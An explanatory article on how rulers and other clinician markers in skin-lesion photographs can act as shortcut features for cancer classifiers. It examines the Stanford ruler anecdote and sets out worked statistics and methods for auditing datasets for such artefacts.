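# Rulers in Tumour Images: How Clinicians' Markers Mislead Cancer Classifiers, and How to Find and Remove Them

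## What the Stanford researchers reported about rulers

A skin-cancer classifier is a program that takes a picture of a mole or other skin lesion and returns a probability that the lesion is malignant. It learns from thousands of pictures for which doctors have already settled the diagnosis. Many of these pictures also show a ruler beside the lesion, a ring of surgical ink, or a bubble in the gel under the lens. An artefact is anything in an image that is not the patient's tissue, or that the camera or the preparation added. A marker is an artefact that a clinician put there on purpose, such as a ruler or ink. When a marker appears more often beside cancers than beside harmless moles, a classifier may learn to use it as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training pictures but has no dependable link to the disease.

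In 2017 Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford University, gave The Daily Beast a much-repeated example of rulers misleading a classifier. He and his colleagues had trained a network on about 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions, and it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions they suspect are tumours, so rulers were associated with cancer in the images.

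Most of that is the reporter's paraphrase. Novoa's direct quotes are a general remark that algorithms can pick up biases, as people do, and a statement that dermatologists in the group's data had tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them. The article also contains a warning that the network could diagnose cancer because of a stray ruler, but Novoa gives no case in which it did.

The researchers published the observation themselves a year later. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) were replying to two other letters, one of them titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?", in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page letter to the Journal of Investigative Dermatology. They mention rulers in a paragraph complaining that dermatology has the least standardised pictures in medicine, which Alex (2023) reproduces in *AI and the ruler*, a post on the Weird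 Universe blog. They write that a training set has to include variation in features such as camera angle, blur, lighting, skin background, pen markings and rulers, and warn that an algorithm will otherwise use the accidental features of photographs to reach its decisions. They give rulers as the example, reporting that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". Like Novoa, they explain that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant in their dataset.

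These two passages, a few sentences each, are the first-hand evidence for the story. To follow them closely, a reader needs some knowledge of how such a network learns and how researchers score it.

### Training and scoring a classifier

The Stanford program was a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that learns visual features from labelled examples. DermNet, a dermatology reference site, describes three stages. First, developers feed in images labelled with the "ground truth", which is the diagnosis from an expert dermatologist or from examining the tissue under a microscope. Layers of filters then turn each image into feature maps, which record where particular edges, colours and textures occur and, deeper in the network, more abstract combinations of them. Finally, a classifier matches the patterns in these maps to the diagnoses. During training, the program compares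 its answer for each image with the label and adjusts the numbers in its filters to bring later answers closer to the labels.

This procedure does not specify which pixels belong to the lesion. A filter that responds to ruler markings reduces the error as well as one that responds to the lesion's ragged border, if the markings appear with the right label often enough.

Researchers then test the network on held-out images, which they did not use in training. A network that has only memorised its training images fails this test, but one that relies on a shortcut may pass if the held-out images come from similar clinics, where the ruler also predicts the diagnosis.

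The pictures are either clinical photographs or dermoscopic images. Clinical photographs come from an ordinary camera or phone and vary a good deal in zoom, angle and lighting. Doctors take dermoscopic images through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin, and these look far more uniform.

For each picture the network gives a number *P* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of malignancy. Someone must choose a threshold *t* to turn that number into a decision: the program calls the lesion malignant if *P* is at least *t*, and benign otherwise. Two fractions describe how well the decisions turn out:

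sensitivity = malignant lesions called malignant ÷ all malignant lesions

specificity = benign lesions called benign ÷ all benign lesions

Another group, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), tested its network on 75 malignant and 304 benign lesions for *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*. At a threshold of 0.5, the network had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 90.8%, meaning it caught 42 of the 75 cancers and correctly cleared 276 of the 304 benign lesions. A lower threshold would catch more of the cancers but raise more false alarms. Overall, 83.9% of the network's answers were correct, compared with the 80.2% that a program answering "benign" every time would have got on the same images.

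Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the two against each other at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the network scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Brinker and colleagues got an AUC of 0.85. An AUC is easily mistaken for the percentage of diagnoses that are correct. Mukherjee (2017), in *Stanford’s Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist*, told readers of Fortune that the Stanford network was about 91% accurate, but the 91% in the study is the AUC.

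### The Nature study of 2017

That study made the network famous before anyone had mentioned rulers. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, assembled 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases from 18 online repositories and from Stanford's own medical centre. Only 3,374 of the images were dermoscopic. The researchers did not train a network from nothing. They took Inception v3, a Google CNN that had already learned to sort about 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories of object, replaced its last layer, and went on training the whole of it on skin. They shrank every picture to 299 by 299 pixels and rotated, cropped and flipped the pictures at random, so that the network would recognise a lesion at any angle. (It would presumably learn to recognise a ruler at any angle too.)

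The researchers trained the network on 757 fine-grained disease classes. To get the overall probability of melanoma, they added the probabilities of all the classes that are types of melanoma.

For the comparison with doctors, the researchers used only lesions with a biopsy result and set three tasks. One was to tell keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The other two were to tell melanomas from nevi, or benign moles, first in standard images and then in dermoscopic ones. For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient.

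| Task | Images in the comparison | Dermatologists | Images in the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrheic keratosis | 65 malignant, 70 benign | 25 | 707 |
| Melanoma or nevus, standard images | 33 malignant, 97 benign | 22 | 225 |
| Melanoma or nevus, dermoscopic images | 71 malignant, 40 benign | 21 | 1,010 |

The AUC was above 0.91 in all three, and it changed by less than 0.03 on the full test sets. The plots show each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity as a single point. Most of the points fell below the network's curve, so for each of those dermatologists there was a threshold at which the network would have had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity.

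The article does not mention rulers. Esteva and colleagues did address a different problem, which was that their collection contained several views of some lesions. They linked similar images and kept each linked group entirely in either the training set or the validation set. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising a lesion it has already seen, but it does not stop one from relying on an object that appears beside thousands of different lesions.

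The researchers published nine saliency maps, one for each of nine disease groups. These are heat maps that shade each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the network's error. From them, the researchers concluded that the network relied on the lesions and ignored background and healthy skin. The influential pixels in these maps do lie mostly on the lesions, but nine images are a small sample from a collection of this size, and the researchers do not say whether any of them included a ruler. The article also has a plot of the network's inner workings in which images of the same disease cluster together, but it does not show which pixels mattered.

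Outsiders cannot easily check how often rulers appeared with cancers in the Stanford training images. According to Esteva and colleagues, restrictions prevent the release of the training and validation images, but the test sets are available from the Edinburgh Dermofit Library and the ISIC Archive, the public collection from which most research datasets in the field draw their images. Brinker and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Stanford group had released neither its training data nor its test data and had not run the network on a public benchmark, so nobody could reproduce or validate the result. The two accounts agree about the training images but are hard to reconcile fully on the test images. Part of the difference may be due to Stanford Hospital, which also supplied test images. The availability statement mentions the hospital only as having to give permission for any data that the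 researchers share on request.

### What the two accounts establish

According to both Novoa and the letter, rulers were more common in the group's pictures of malignant lesions, and the network classified pictures with rulers as malignant more often. The published evidence is weakest for the most interesting inference from these findings, that the network had learned to treat the ruler itself as a sign of cancer.

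Even a flawless classifier that ignores rulers could call lesions malignant more often when a ruler is present, simply by diagnosing them correctly. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pictures with a ruler show a cancer, against 20 of every 100 without one. (These numbers are invented, since the group gave none.) The flawless classifier will call 60% of the ruler pictures malignant and 20% of the others. Showing that the ruler itself affects a classifier requires a difference that remains when the lesion is held constant. The cleanest way to find one is to compare two pictures of the same lesion that differ only in whether the marker is present. Researchers later made that comparison for another network, using scale bars.

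The Stanford group may have made some such check. They had the network, the images and the expertise to interpret them, and their explanation is plausible given how CNNs learn. But they describe no test in the letter's paragraph on rulers, and they use the cautious verb "appeared". The paragraph reads like an observation they made while working with the system and thought worth passing on.

Both accounts also omit the size of the effect. "More likely" would be true if a ruler raised the network's score from 0.48 to 0.52, which matters only for borderline lesions when the threshold is 0.5, but also if it raised the score from 0.1 to 0.9. These would be very different clinical problems. Neither account includes the claim that the network ignored the lesion.

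The sources also leave some doubt about which images the observation concerns. The Daily Beast places it in "the set of biopsy images", which it earlier describes as the images the researchers used to test the network against dermatologists. Narla and colleagues write only of "our dataset" and "our work". These phrases could refer to the training images, the test images or both, and may not refer to the exact version of the network that appeared in Nature.

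### How the story grew

Later versions dropped the hedges. Alex went looking for the letter after meeting the tale in several places, and he quotes one of them, in which a check with "saliency methods" had revealed that the "single most influential thing" the model looked for was a ruler. No such finding appears in the letter's paragraph or in Novoa's interview. The saliency maps that the Stanford group did publish point the other way. The same retelling has it that medical images of cancerous lesions include a ruler for scale, as though they all did, where Novoa had described a tendency. (Alex takes the 2018 letter for the original source, but the interview came first.)

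The trade press has also repeated the strong version. *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, a Physics World article about X-rays, opens with the example of a network trained to diagnose malignant lesions that turned out "to actually be looking for" a ruler. The word "actually" is misleading because it implies that the network used nothing else. *Ruler* (2024), a doctor's blog post about a conversation with high-school students, describes the machine as "a ruler detector instead" that reports cancer whenever a ruler is in the image. The post is a minor source, but it shows the form the story had taken after seven years.

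Figures in the Nature article rule out this version for the network described there. A program that used only the presence or absence of a ruler could give only two answers, one for pictures with a ruler and one for pictures without. Besides the cancer tasks, Esteva and colleagues had the network sort images into nine groups of disease, and they averaged its accuracy over the nine. A program with two answers would get every picture in the other seven groups wrong, so its average could not exceed two ninths, or about 22%. Two dermatologists who sorted a sample of the images scored 53.3% and 55.0%. The network reached 55.4%, so it must have learned a great deal else, whatever use it made of rulers.

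The same reasoning is weaker for the cancer tasks, where two answers are all that anyone needs. Let *p* be the share of malignant test images that contain a ruler and *q* the share of benign ones. A pure ruler detector ranks a malignant image above a benign one when only the malignant image has a ruler, and ties count as half, which gives

AUC = ½ + (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2.

To reach 0.91, the share of cancers photographed with rulers and the share of benign lesions photographed with them would have to differ by 82 percentage points, for example 90% and 8%. The network would have needed a gap that wide in three separate test sets, one of them dermoscopic. Novoa's phrase "tended to" does not suggest such a large and consistent difference.

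### Rulers and the headline result

A network can diagnose lesions competently and still score a few points higher because of rulers. No published analysis appears to show whether this happened in the comparison with dermatologists. There is no count of rulers in the test sets and no separate AUC for pictures with and without them.

Rulers could have raised or lowered the score, if they had any effect, depending on which test images contained them. If they accompanied cancers in the test images as they did in the group's data generally, the shortcut would have raised the score, because the lesions it pushed towards "malignant" would mostly have been malignant. The reference to biopsy images in The Daily Beast fits that reading. However, clinicians had been worried enough to biopsy every lesion in those test sets, including the benign ones. If dermatologists use rulers when they are worried,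 rulers should separate benign from malignant lesions less sharply there than in a collection with many moles that never worried anyone.

The dermatologists compared with the network also judged photographs, so they could see any ruler in the frame, and a dermatologist knows why a colleague would measure a mole. Rulers may therefore have helped the doctors too, and an inflated AUC for the network would not translate directly into an unfair advantage over them.

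Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators measured the effect of such markers in X-rays, in work described in the Physics World article. They trained three networks to tell normal from abnormal images, using 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand that often carried printed labels, such as the letters that distinguish left from right. The network given the original images had an AUC of 0.844, the one given images with the labels covered had 0.857, and the one given only the labels had 0.638. The labels carried some information about the diagnosis, and heat maps for the first network focused on them in 89% of 500 test images, yet the network without them did slightly better. A marker can therefore dominate the heat maps and contribute little or nothing to the score, which is a reason not to guess the effect of Stanford's rulers from the anecdote.

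A weakness in the testing methods of the period matters more for the headline figure than rulers alone. *What is AI?*, a 2020 review of the field, counts the Stanford work among studies in which developers generally trained and tested a network on the same dataset. It also describes an outside test of a different group's network. The developers had reported an AUC of 0.91, but on images from the ISIC Archive, which were new to the network, it correctly diagnosed 29 lesions out of 100. Nobody has tied that poor result to rulers, and lighting, cameras or the mix of patients could each have contributed. The Stanford test images came from three biopsy-proven collections, which is better than a random slice of the training data, but the researchers list the same three among the sources of their full dataset. If dermatologists at those institutions routinely measured the lesions that worried them,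 the network would have scored higher on their photographs by treating rulers as a sign of cancer.

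## How a ruler comes to predict cancer

A dermatologist examines a mole and suspects melanoma. She lays a ruler beside it, photographs it and takes a biopsy, which a pathologist uses to make the diagnosis. If the photograph later enters a training set, that diagnosis becomes its label. She placed the ruler before anyone knew the diagnosis, so it can reflect only her suspicion. But dermatologists suspect the right lesions much more often than chance, so rulers are more common in photographs of cancers than in photographs of benign lesions.

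Like Novoa, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) write in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) instead write in *Interpretations are Useful* that doctors often want to show a lesion's size after diagnosing it as cancerous. A ruler added after a diagnosis would be a stronger clue to cancer than one added on first suspicion. Neither paper gives data on when or why clinicians measure, but clinicians probably do both.

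The label may also depend partly on clinical opinion. In the public dataset that Rieger and colleagues used, some diagnoses came from pathology and the others from a consensus of experts. Where experts supplied the label, the impression that led someone to use a ruler could have influenced the label too. By contrast, in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a prospective study, dermatologists photographed each suspected melanoma before its removal, and at least one experienced pathologist diagnosed every lesion.

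### Label leakage

This problem is generally called label leakage. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism-screening models, defines it as the use of predictors that contain information derived from the target or causally downstream of it. A ruler fits that definition because the cancer changes the mole's appearance, which worries the doctor and leads her to measure it. But the definition also covers a melanoma's ragged border, which is causally downstream of the cancer too and which a classifier ought to use.

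*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) has a definition of an information leak that works better here. It defines a leak as information in the training data that would not be present when somebody uses the model. Whether a ruler leaks the label then depends on the user. It does if the user is a patient photographing a mole at home, because no dermatologist has judged that mole suspicious enough to measure. It doesn't if the user is a dermatologist who still measures worrying lesions, but then the program is partly repeating her own opinion.

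Other leaks are much more direct. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examines models that predict what will happen to a patient during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that staff finalise only after discharge. One of the codes is for brain death, so a model that uses it to predict survival already has the outcome among its inputs. A ruler is a weaker clue because a dermatologist who suspects cancer can be wrong.

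Still, clinicians' actions can predict a good deal. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using demographic and admission details and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, which included blood tests but not their results. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model with access to full medical records. The comparison is loose because the two came from different hospitals, and demographic and admission details alone supplied most of the signal. The researchers worry that such models are "looking over clinicians' shoulders", as would a skin classifier that relies on rulers.

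### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 images, of which 200 are malignant. Its dermatologists put a ruler in 60% of the malignant images and 15% of the benign ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Malignant | Benign | Total | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 120 | 120 | 240 | 50% |
| Without a ruler | 80 | 680 | 760 | 10.5% |
| All images | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

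A program that used only the ruler would estimate a 50% chance of cancer when a ruler is present and 10.5% when it is absent. By the formula for a pure ruler detector, its AUC would be ½ + (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.725, far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The invented gap between 60% and 15% is larger than the one in a "very rough" count by Rieger and colleagues, who found rulers in 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones. Those figures would give an AUC of only 0.54.

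A real classifier sees the lesion as well, and the way the two kinds of evidence combine is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. In this clinic the odds before looking at a picture are 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25. A ruler is four times as common in malignant images as in benign ones, so finding one multiplies the odds by 4. The absence of a ruler multiplies them by 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47. If appearance and ruler are independent given the diagnosis, then

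odds of cancer = 0.25 × factor for the ruler × factor for the appearance.

Suppose a nevus looks harmless enough to halve the odds of cancer. Without a ruler, the odds are 0.25 × 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.059, a risk of about 5.6%. With a ruler, they are 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, a risk of 33%. If the clinic treats any risk above 20% as malignant, the ruler alone changes a correct result into a false positive.

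The same arithmetic can cause a classifier to miss a cancer. If a melanoma's appearance doubles the odds of cancer, that alone would put the risk at 33%. Without a ruler in the photograph, the estimate falls to 19%, just under the threshold.

The independence assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it conflicts with the causal explanation. If dermatologists measure lesions because of how they look, ugly nevi will have rulers more often than other nevi, and a classifier that has already taken the ugliness into account should give the ruler less weight. An extreme case fits the same table. Suppose 160 of the malignant lesions and 160 of the benign ones look worrying, and dermatologists measure three quarters of the worrying lesions and none of the others. Rulers again appear in 120 malignant and 120 benign images. But a worrying lesion now has a 50% chance of being malignant whether or not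 there is a ruler beside it, so a classifier that could recognise worrying lesions perfectly would gain nothing from the ruler.

When a classifier also has the lesion's pixels, a ruler adds whatever the dermatologist knew that the network does not get from those pixels. Some of that information is not in the photograph, such as a patient's remark that the mole has grown. The rest is visible, but the network has not learned to recognise it. The counts in the table therefore do not determine how much a ruler adds to such a classifier.

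### Why training rewards the ruler

Training reduces an error called the loss. For a single image, the loss is usually −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A program that gives each of the clinic's 1,000 images a 20% probability of cancer has an average loss of 0.500. A program that detects only rulers, and gives 50% to images with a ruler and 10.5% to those without, has an average loss of 0.422, which is about 16% lower. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) makes the general point that a network exploits such correlations because they help reduce the loss.

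Rulers are also easy to detect. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each of seven kinds of artefact, and the one for rulers reached an AUC of 0.982 on images from the collection it had trained on. With 90% of the pixels covered, it still reached 0.881. On a different collection it reached only 0.703, so a ruler detector may depend on the style of ruler or photograph in its training images. For comparison, they cite a 2018 competition to outline the skin structures that dermatologists look for, in which the best entry scored about 0.3 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. The comparison exaggerates the difference because outlining something is harder than detecting whether it is present, but straight lines at regular intervals are surely simpler to learn than the subtle patterns inside a melanoma.

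Networks trained to diagnose lesions can develop ruler detectors. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a single unit in a skin-lesion network that responds to scale bars. The network used this unit slightly more for melanoma.

### Why a held-out test misses it

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Shortcut learning is the acquisition of such a rule in place of the one the developers intended. (Their shortcut is a whole decision rule. The feature it relies on, here the ruler, they call a shortcut feature.)

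They distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, such as memorising the training images. An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting, but a shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network sorted new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. The original test could not have shown this, because at least three rules would have passed it: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

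The same thing happens if the developers set aside 200 of the clinic's 1,000 images at random for testing. About 40 will be malignant and 160 benign, and about 24 in each group will have rulers. The ruler is as good a clue in this test set as it was in training, so a ruler detector still has an AUC of 0.725. Collecting another 100,000 images from the same clinic would only make the estimate more precise.

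### When measuring habits change

The classifier's reliance on rulers causes errors in clinics with different measuring habits. Suppose cancer is just as common in a new clinic, but the dermatologists there measure every lesion. A ruler no longer indicates suspicion, but the network still multiplies every lesion's odds of cancer by 4. A lesion whose appearance implies a risk of only 6% will reach the 20% threshold, so the clinic will get many false alarms. In a clinic that never uses rulers, the network multiplies all the odds by 0.47. A lesion there needs an appearance-based risk of about 35% before the network classifies it as malignant, so the clinic will miss cancers.

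A real network is unlikely to combine its evidence so neatly, but the example shows a weakness in the AUC, the usual score. In both new clinics, every lesion's odds are multiplied by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The AUC would therefore lose only what the ruler had contributed, and it would not show that the threshold was badly wrong.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tests that doctors order out of concern and tests that everybody gets. They cite a finding that, on average, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but taken at unusual times. A blood test in the middle of the night usually means that a doctor is worried, whereas a routine morning test does not. If clinicians measured every mole, a ruler in the image would no longer be a sign of concern either.

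Lasko and colleagues object to treating this kind of inference as cheating. They point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and they see no reason why a model should not use the same information if it can infer it from the data. This defence is reasonable for a program used only where its developers trained it, but weaker for one used elsewhere. Novoa's group hoped, according to The Daily Beast, to turn theirs into a smartphone app for practically any physician in the world. Even in the original clinic, if a dermatologist picks up a ruler because she suspects cancer, and the program raises its estimate because of the ruler, she counts her own suspicion twice when she takes that estimate as a second opinion.

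### The ruler and the size of the lesion

A ruler also has a legitimate use, which is to show how big the lesion is. Diameter is the D in the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues (2025) write in *GraphDerm* that a lesion is particularly concerning if its diameter is more than 6 mm.

A photograph without a scale does not show a lesion's actual size. A lesion 140 pixels across is 7 mm wide if the image has 20 pixels to the millimetre, and 4 mm wide if it has 35. Bissoto and colleagues note that no guidelines keep lesion sizes comparable across images. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded asymmetry, border and colour in 100 dermoscopic images but left out diameter because most of the images had no scale.

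Reading size from a ruler takes several steps. In the method of Yousefzadeh and colleagues, one network marks the ruler's pixels. The program then calculates how often two marked pixels lie a given distance apart, which produces peaks at the spacing of the ticks, and a small network converts that pattern into pixels per millimetre. Another network outlines the lesion, and the program calculates its area and perimeter in real units. The full system had an AUC of 0.981, against 0.944 for a network that used only images. However, it also used the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location on the body and each image's source dataset, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

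An ordinary classifier could in principle learn to judge size from a ruler in a similar way, and the Stanford group's observation does not rule this out. Adding a ruler to images would help distinguish the two explanations. If a network uses the ruler to judge size, the score of a 3 mm mole should fall and that of a 9 mm mole should rise, whereas if it responds to the ruler's presence, both scores should rise. The Stanford network seems more likely to have responded to presence, because that requires only detecting a ruler, while judging size requires relating the spacing of the ticks to the width of the lesion. Yousefzadeh and colleagues kept their images at 512 by 512 pixels because ruler ticks are so thin. The Stanford network received images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which many ticks may have been too blurred to count.

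Developers can also give a classifier the size of a spot without a ruler in the image. For example, one record in the ISIC Archive stores the diameter of a benign spot, 5.00 mm, as a number alongside the image. A classifier could take that number as a separate input.

### Clinics, cameras and weak artefacts

A ruler can predict cancer even when its presence doesn't depend on a dermatologist's suspicion. For example, a dataset might combine 500 images from a specialist centre, where 40% of the lesions are malignant and staff measure all of them, with 500 from a screening clinic, where 5% are malignant and staff measure none. Within each clinic, the ruler doesn't help distinguish cancers from benign lesions. In the pooled data, 40% of images with a ruler show cancer, compared with 5% of those without, and the ruler alone gives an AUC of about 0.75. This is slightly higher than in the worked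 example, although here the ruler indicates only which clinic took the picture.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case of this in chest X-rays. A network for detecting pneumonia did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

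Attia and Mukherjee point out that the camera can also reveal which clinic a skin image came from, because dermatoscopes darken the corners of a picture and the shape of the dark ring differs between devices and therefore between clinics. A network trained on images pooled from several clinics may thus use both rulers and dark corners to identify the clinic, and could still use the corners if the rulers were removed.

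Several weak clues can also combine into a strong one. Suppose four artefacts each multiply the odds of cancer by 1.5. Any one alone would raise a 20% risk to 27%. If they are independent given the diagnosis, all four together multiply the odds by about 5, more than the ruler did in the worked example, and raise the risk to 56%. But artefacts from the same clinic tend to occur together, so the fourth would add less than the first.

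Bissoto and colleagues raised this possibility after marking seven kinds of artefact in two datasets by hand and finding only modest correlations with malignancy. They thought it more likely that the bias came from subtle differences in equipment or procedure that networks can detect but people cannot see. Both explanations could be true. Their images certainly contained useful information outside the lesion. Networks trained on pictures with a black box over the lesion, covering at least 70% of the image, had an AUC of 0.711, which fell to 0.598 when the researchers also replaced the surroundings with an average background. The skin around a lesion can carry diagnostic information, so part of that difference may be legitimate.

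## Counting markers in a dataset before training

An association between rulers and cancer exists in the images and their labels before anyone trains a network on them, so a developer can look for it first. The audit goes in this order:

1. List the artefacts that appear in the images.
2. Record which images contain each one, by hand or with a detector.
3. Tabulate each artefact against the diagnosis.
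4. Repeat the table for each clinic that supplied images.
5. Compare the training and test sets, and make sure that no lesion is in both.

These tables can reveal markers that would help a network. Finding out whether a trained network uses them takes a separate test.

### Listing and labelling the artefacts

Bissoto and colleagues (2020) looked for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, and patches stuck to the skin. Hair belongs to the patient, but it counts here because it covers the lesion. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) lists only hair, frames, rulers and "other", but it counts short, shaved hair separately. That could matter because, if a clinician shaved the skin to examine a worrying mole, the stubble is a sign of suspicion much as a ruler is.

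Some artefacts have no outline, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*). People can't label these reliably by eye, so the best substitute is to record the clinic and the camera.

Labelling by hand is slow but feasible for tens of thousands of images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, labelled 35,574 images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges, competitions that use pictures from the ISIC Archive. They found ink with a colour threshold and checked the results by eye, but labelled the rulers entirely by hand.

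The people labelling should not see the diagnosis, since someone who expects rulers beside melanomas may search those images harder. Two people should also label some of the same images, so that the developer can measure how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the easy agreement on images that contain no markers. If two people each marked a random 5% of the images as having rulers, they would agree on 90.5% of the images, but kappa would be 0. For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, one specialist labelled 2,000 real images and 4,000 synthetic ones. In a check of agreement on a small sample, the mean kappa was over 0.7, and kappa was highest for rulers and lowest for "other".

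### Using a detector

The ruler detector described earlier was one of seven. Bissoto and colleagues labelled 2,594 ISIC images by hand, along with 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for teaching dermatologists. These are the AUCs of all seven detectors, which they trained on the ISIC images:

| Artefact | ISIC | ISIC, 90% of pixels covered | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 |
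| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | none present |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| Gel borders | 0.934 | 0.796 | none present |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 |

The detectors for rulers and ink were among the best on ISIC, but their performance fell the most on the Atlas, probably because clinics use different rulers and pens. A developer should therefore label a few hundred images from each new source by hand before trusting a detector on that source.

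This affects later work on the ISIC 2019 training set, which has 25,331 images. Bissoto and colleagues and *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) both labelled it with detectors trained on the 2018 images. Almost half of the 2019 images come from a hospital in Barcelona, and the detectors may have been less accurate on those than the ISIC column suggests.

Pahde and colleagues have a quicker way to find a rare artefact. They start with a few known examples and find the direction in a network's internal activations that distinguishes images with the artefact from images without it. They then score every other image by how far its activations lie along that direction. People inspect the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and fit the direction again. This means inspecting far fewer images, but those far down the ranking may go unchecked, so the method is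 more useful for collecting examples than for counting how many images contain the artefact.

### Measuring the association

In the invented clinic with 1,000 images, 120 of the 200 malignant lesions and 120 of the 800 benign ones have a ruler. The odds ratio divides the odds of cancer in images with a ruler by the odds in images without one:

odds ratio = (120 × 680) ÷ (120 × 80) = 8.5

A value of 1 would mean no association. Another 1,000 images from the same clinic would give slightly different counts, so an auditor should also calculate a 95% interval, which is simplest on a logarithmic scale:

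ln 8.5 ± 1.96 × √(1/120 + 1/120 + 1/80 + 1/680) = 2.14 ± 0.34

Converted back, the interval runs from about 6.0 to 12.0, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The other common measure is phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (120 × 680 − 120 × 80) ÷ √(240 × 760 × 200 × 800) = 0.42

Phi is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the ruler matches the diagnosis in every image. (Bissoto and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which gives the same number as phi for yes-or-no variables.)

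Labelling errors usually weaken both measures. If a detector finds 90% of the rulers but also flags 10% of the images without one, it will flag 116 malignant and 176 benign images, and the odds ratio will fall from 8.5 to 4.9. The errors have a larger effect when the artefact is rare. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of 25,000 clean images produces 500 false detections, which may outnumber the real rulers.

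Phi also stays low when an artefact is rare, however strongly it is associated with the diagnosis. An auditor who looks only at correlations can therefore miss a marker that almost always appears beside a cancer.

### What the counts show in ISIC and the Atlas

The modest correlations with malignancy that Bissoto and colleagues found are consistent with the Stanford group's result, because the Stanford collection consisted mostly of ordinary photographs from other sources. The ruler effect depends on who took the pictures and when they used a ruler, so it may be strong in one collection and absent in another. The Atlas is unusual even among dermoscopic collections, since its editors included many difficult and exceptional lesions for teaching.

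Researchers have since published several counts for the ISIC 2019 training set. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) report in *ICON decomposition* how many rulers and band-aids Pahde and colleagues labelled. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through the whole collection again for *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* and counted 13 times as many rulers.

| Artefact | Images | Share of 25,331 | Count from |
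|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 9,187 | 36.3% | Wegley and colleagues |
| Rulers | 3,445 | 13.6% | Wegley and colleagues |
| Visible microscope lens | 795 | 3.1% | Rane and colleagues |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% | Wegley and colleagues |
| Rulers | 260 | 1.0% | Rane and colleagues |
| Band-aids | 184 | 0.7% | Rane and colleagues |

Rane and colleagues report a correlation (phi) of 0.18 between the 260 rulers and melanoma. This is close to the highest possible value because rulers are so rare in these labels. If about 18% of the images show melanomas, the correlation would reach only 0.22 even if every ruler were beside one. A correlation of 0.18 would then mean that roughly 220 of the 260 ruler images show melanomas. That gives an odds ratio of around 25 or 30, about three times that of the invented clinic, although the correlation is less than half as large.

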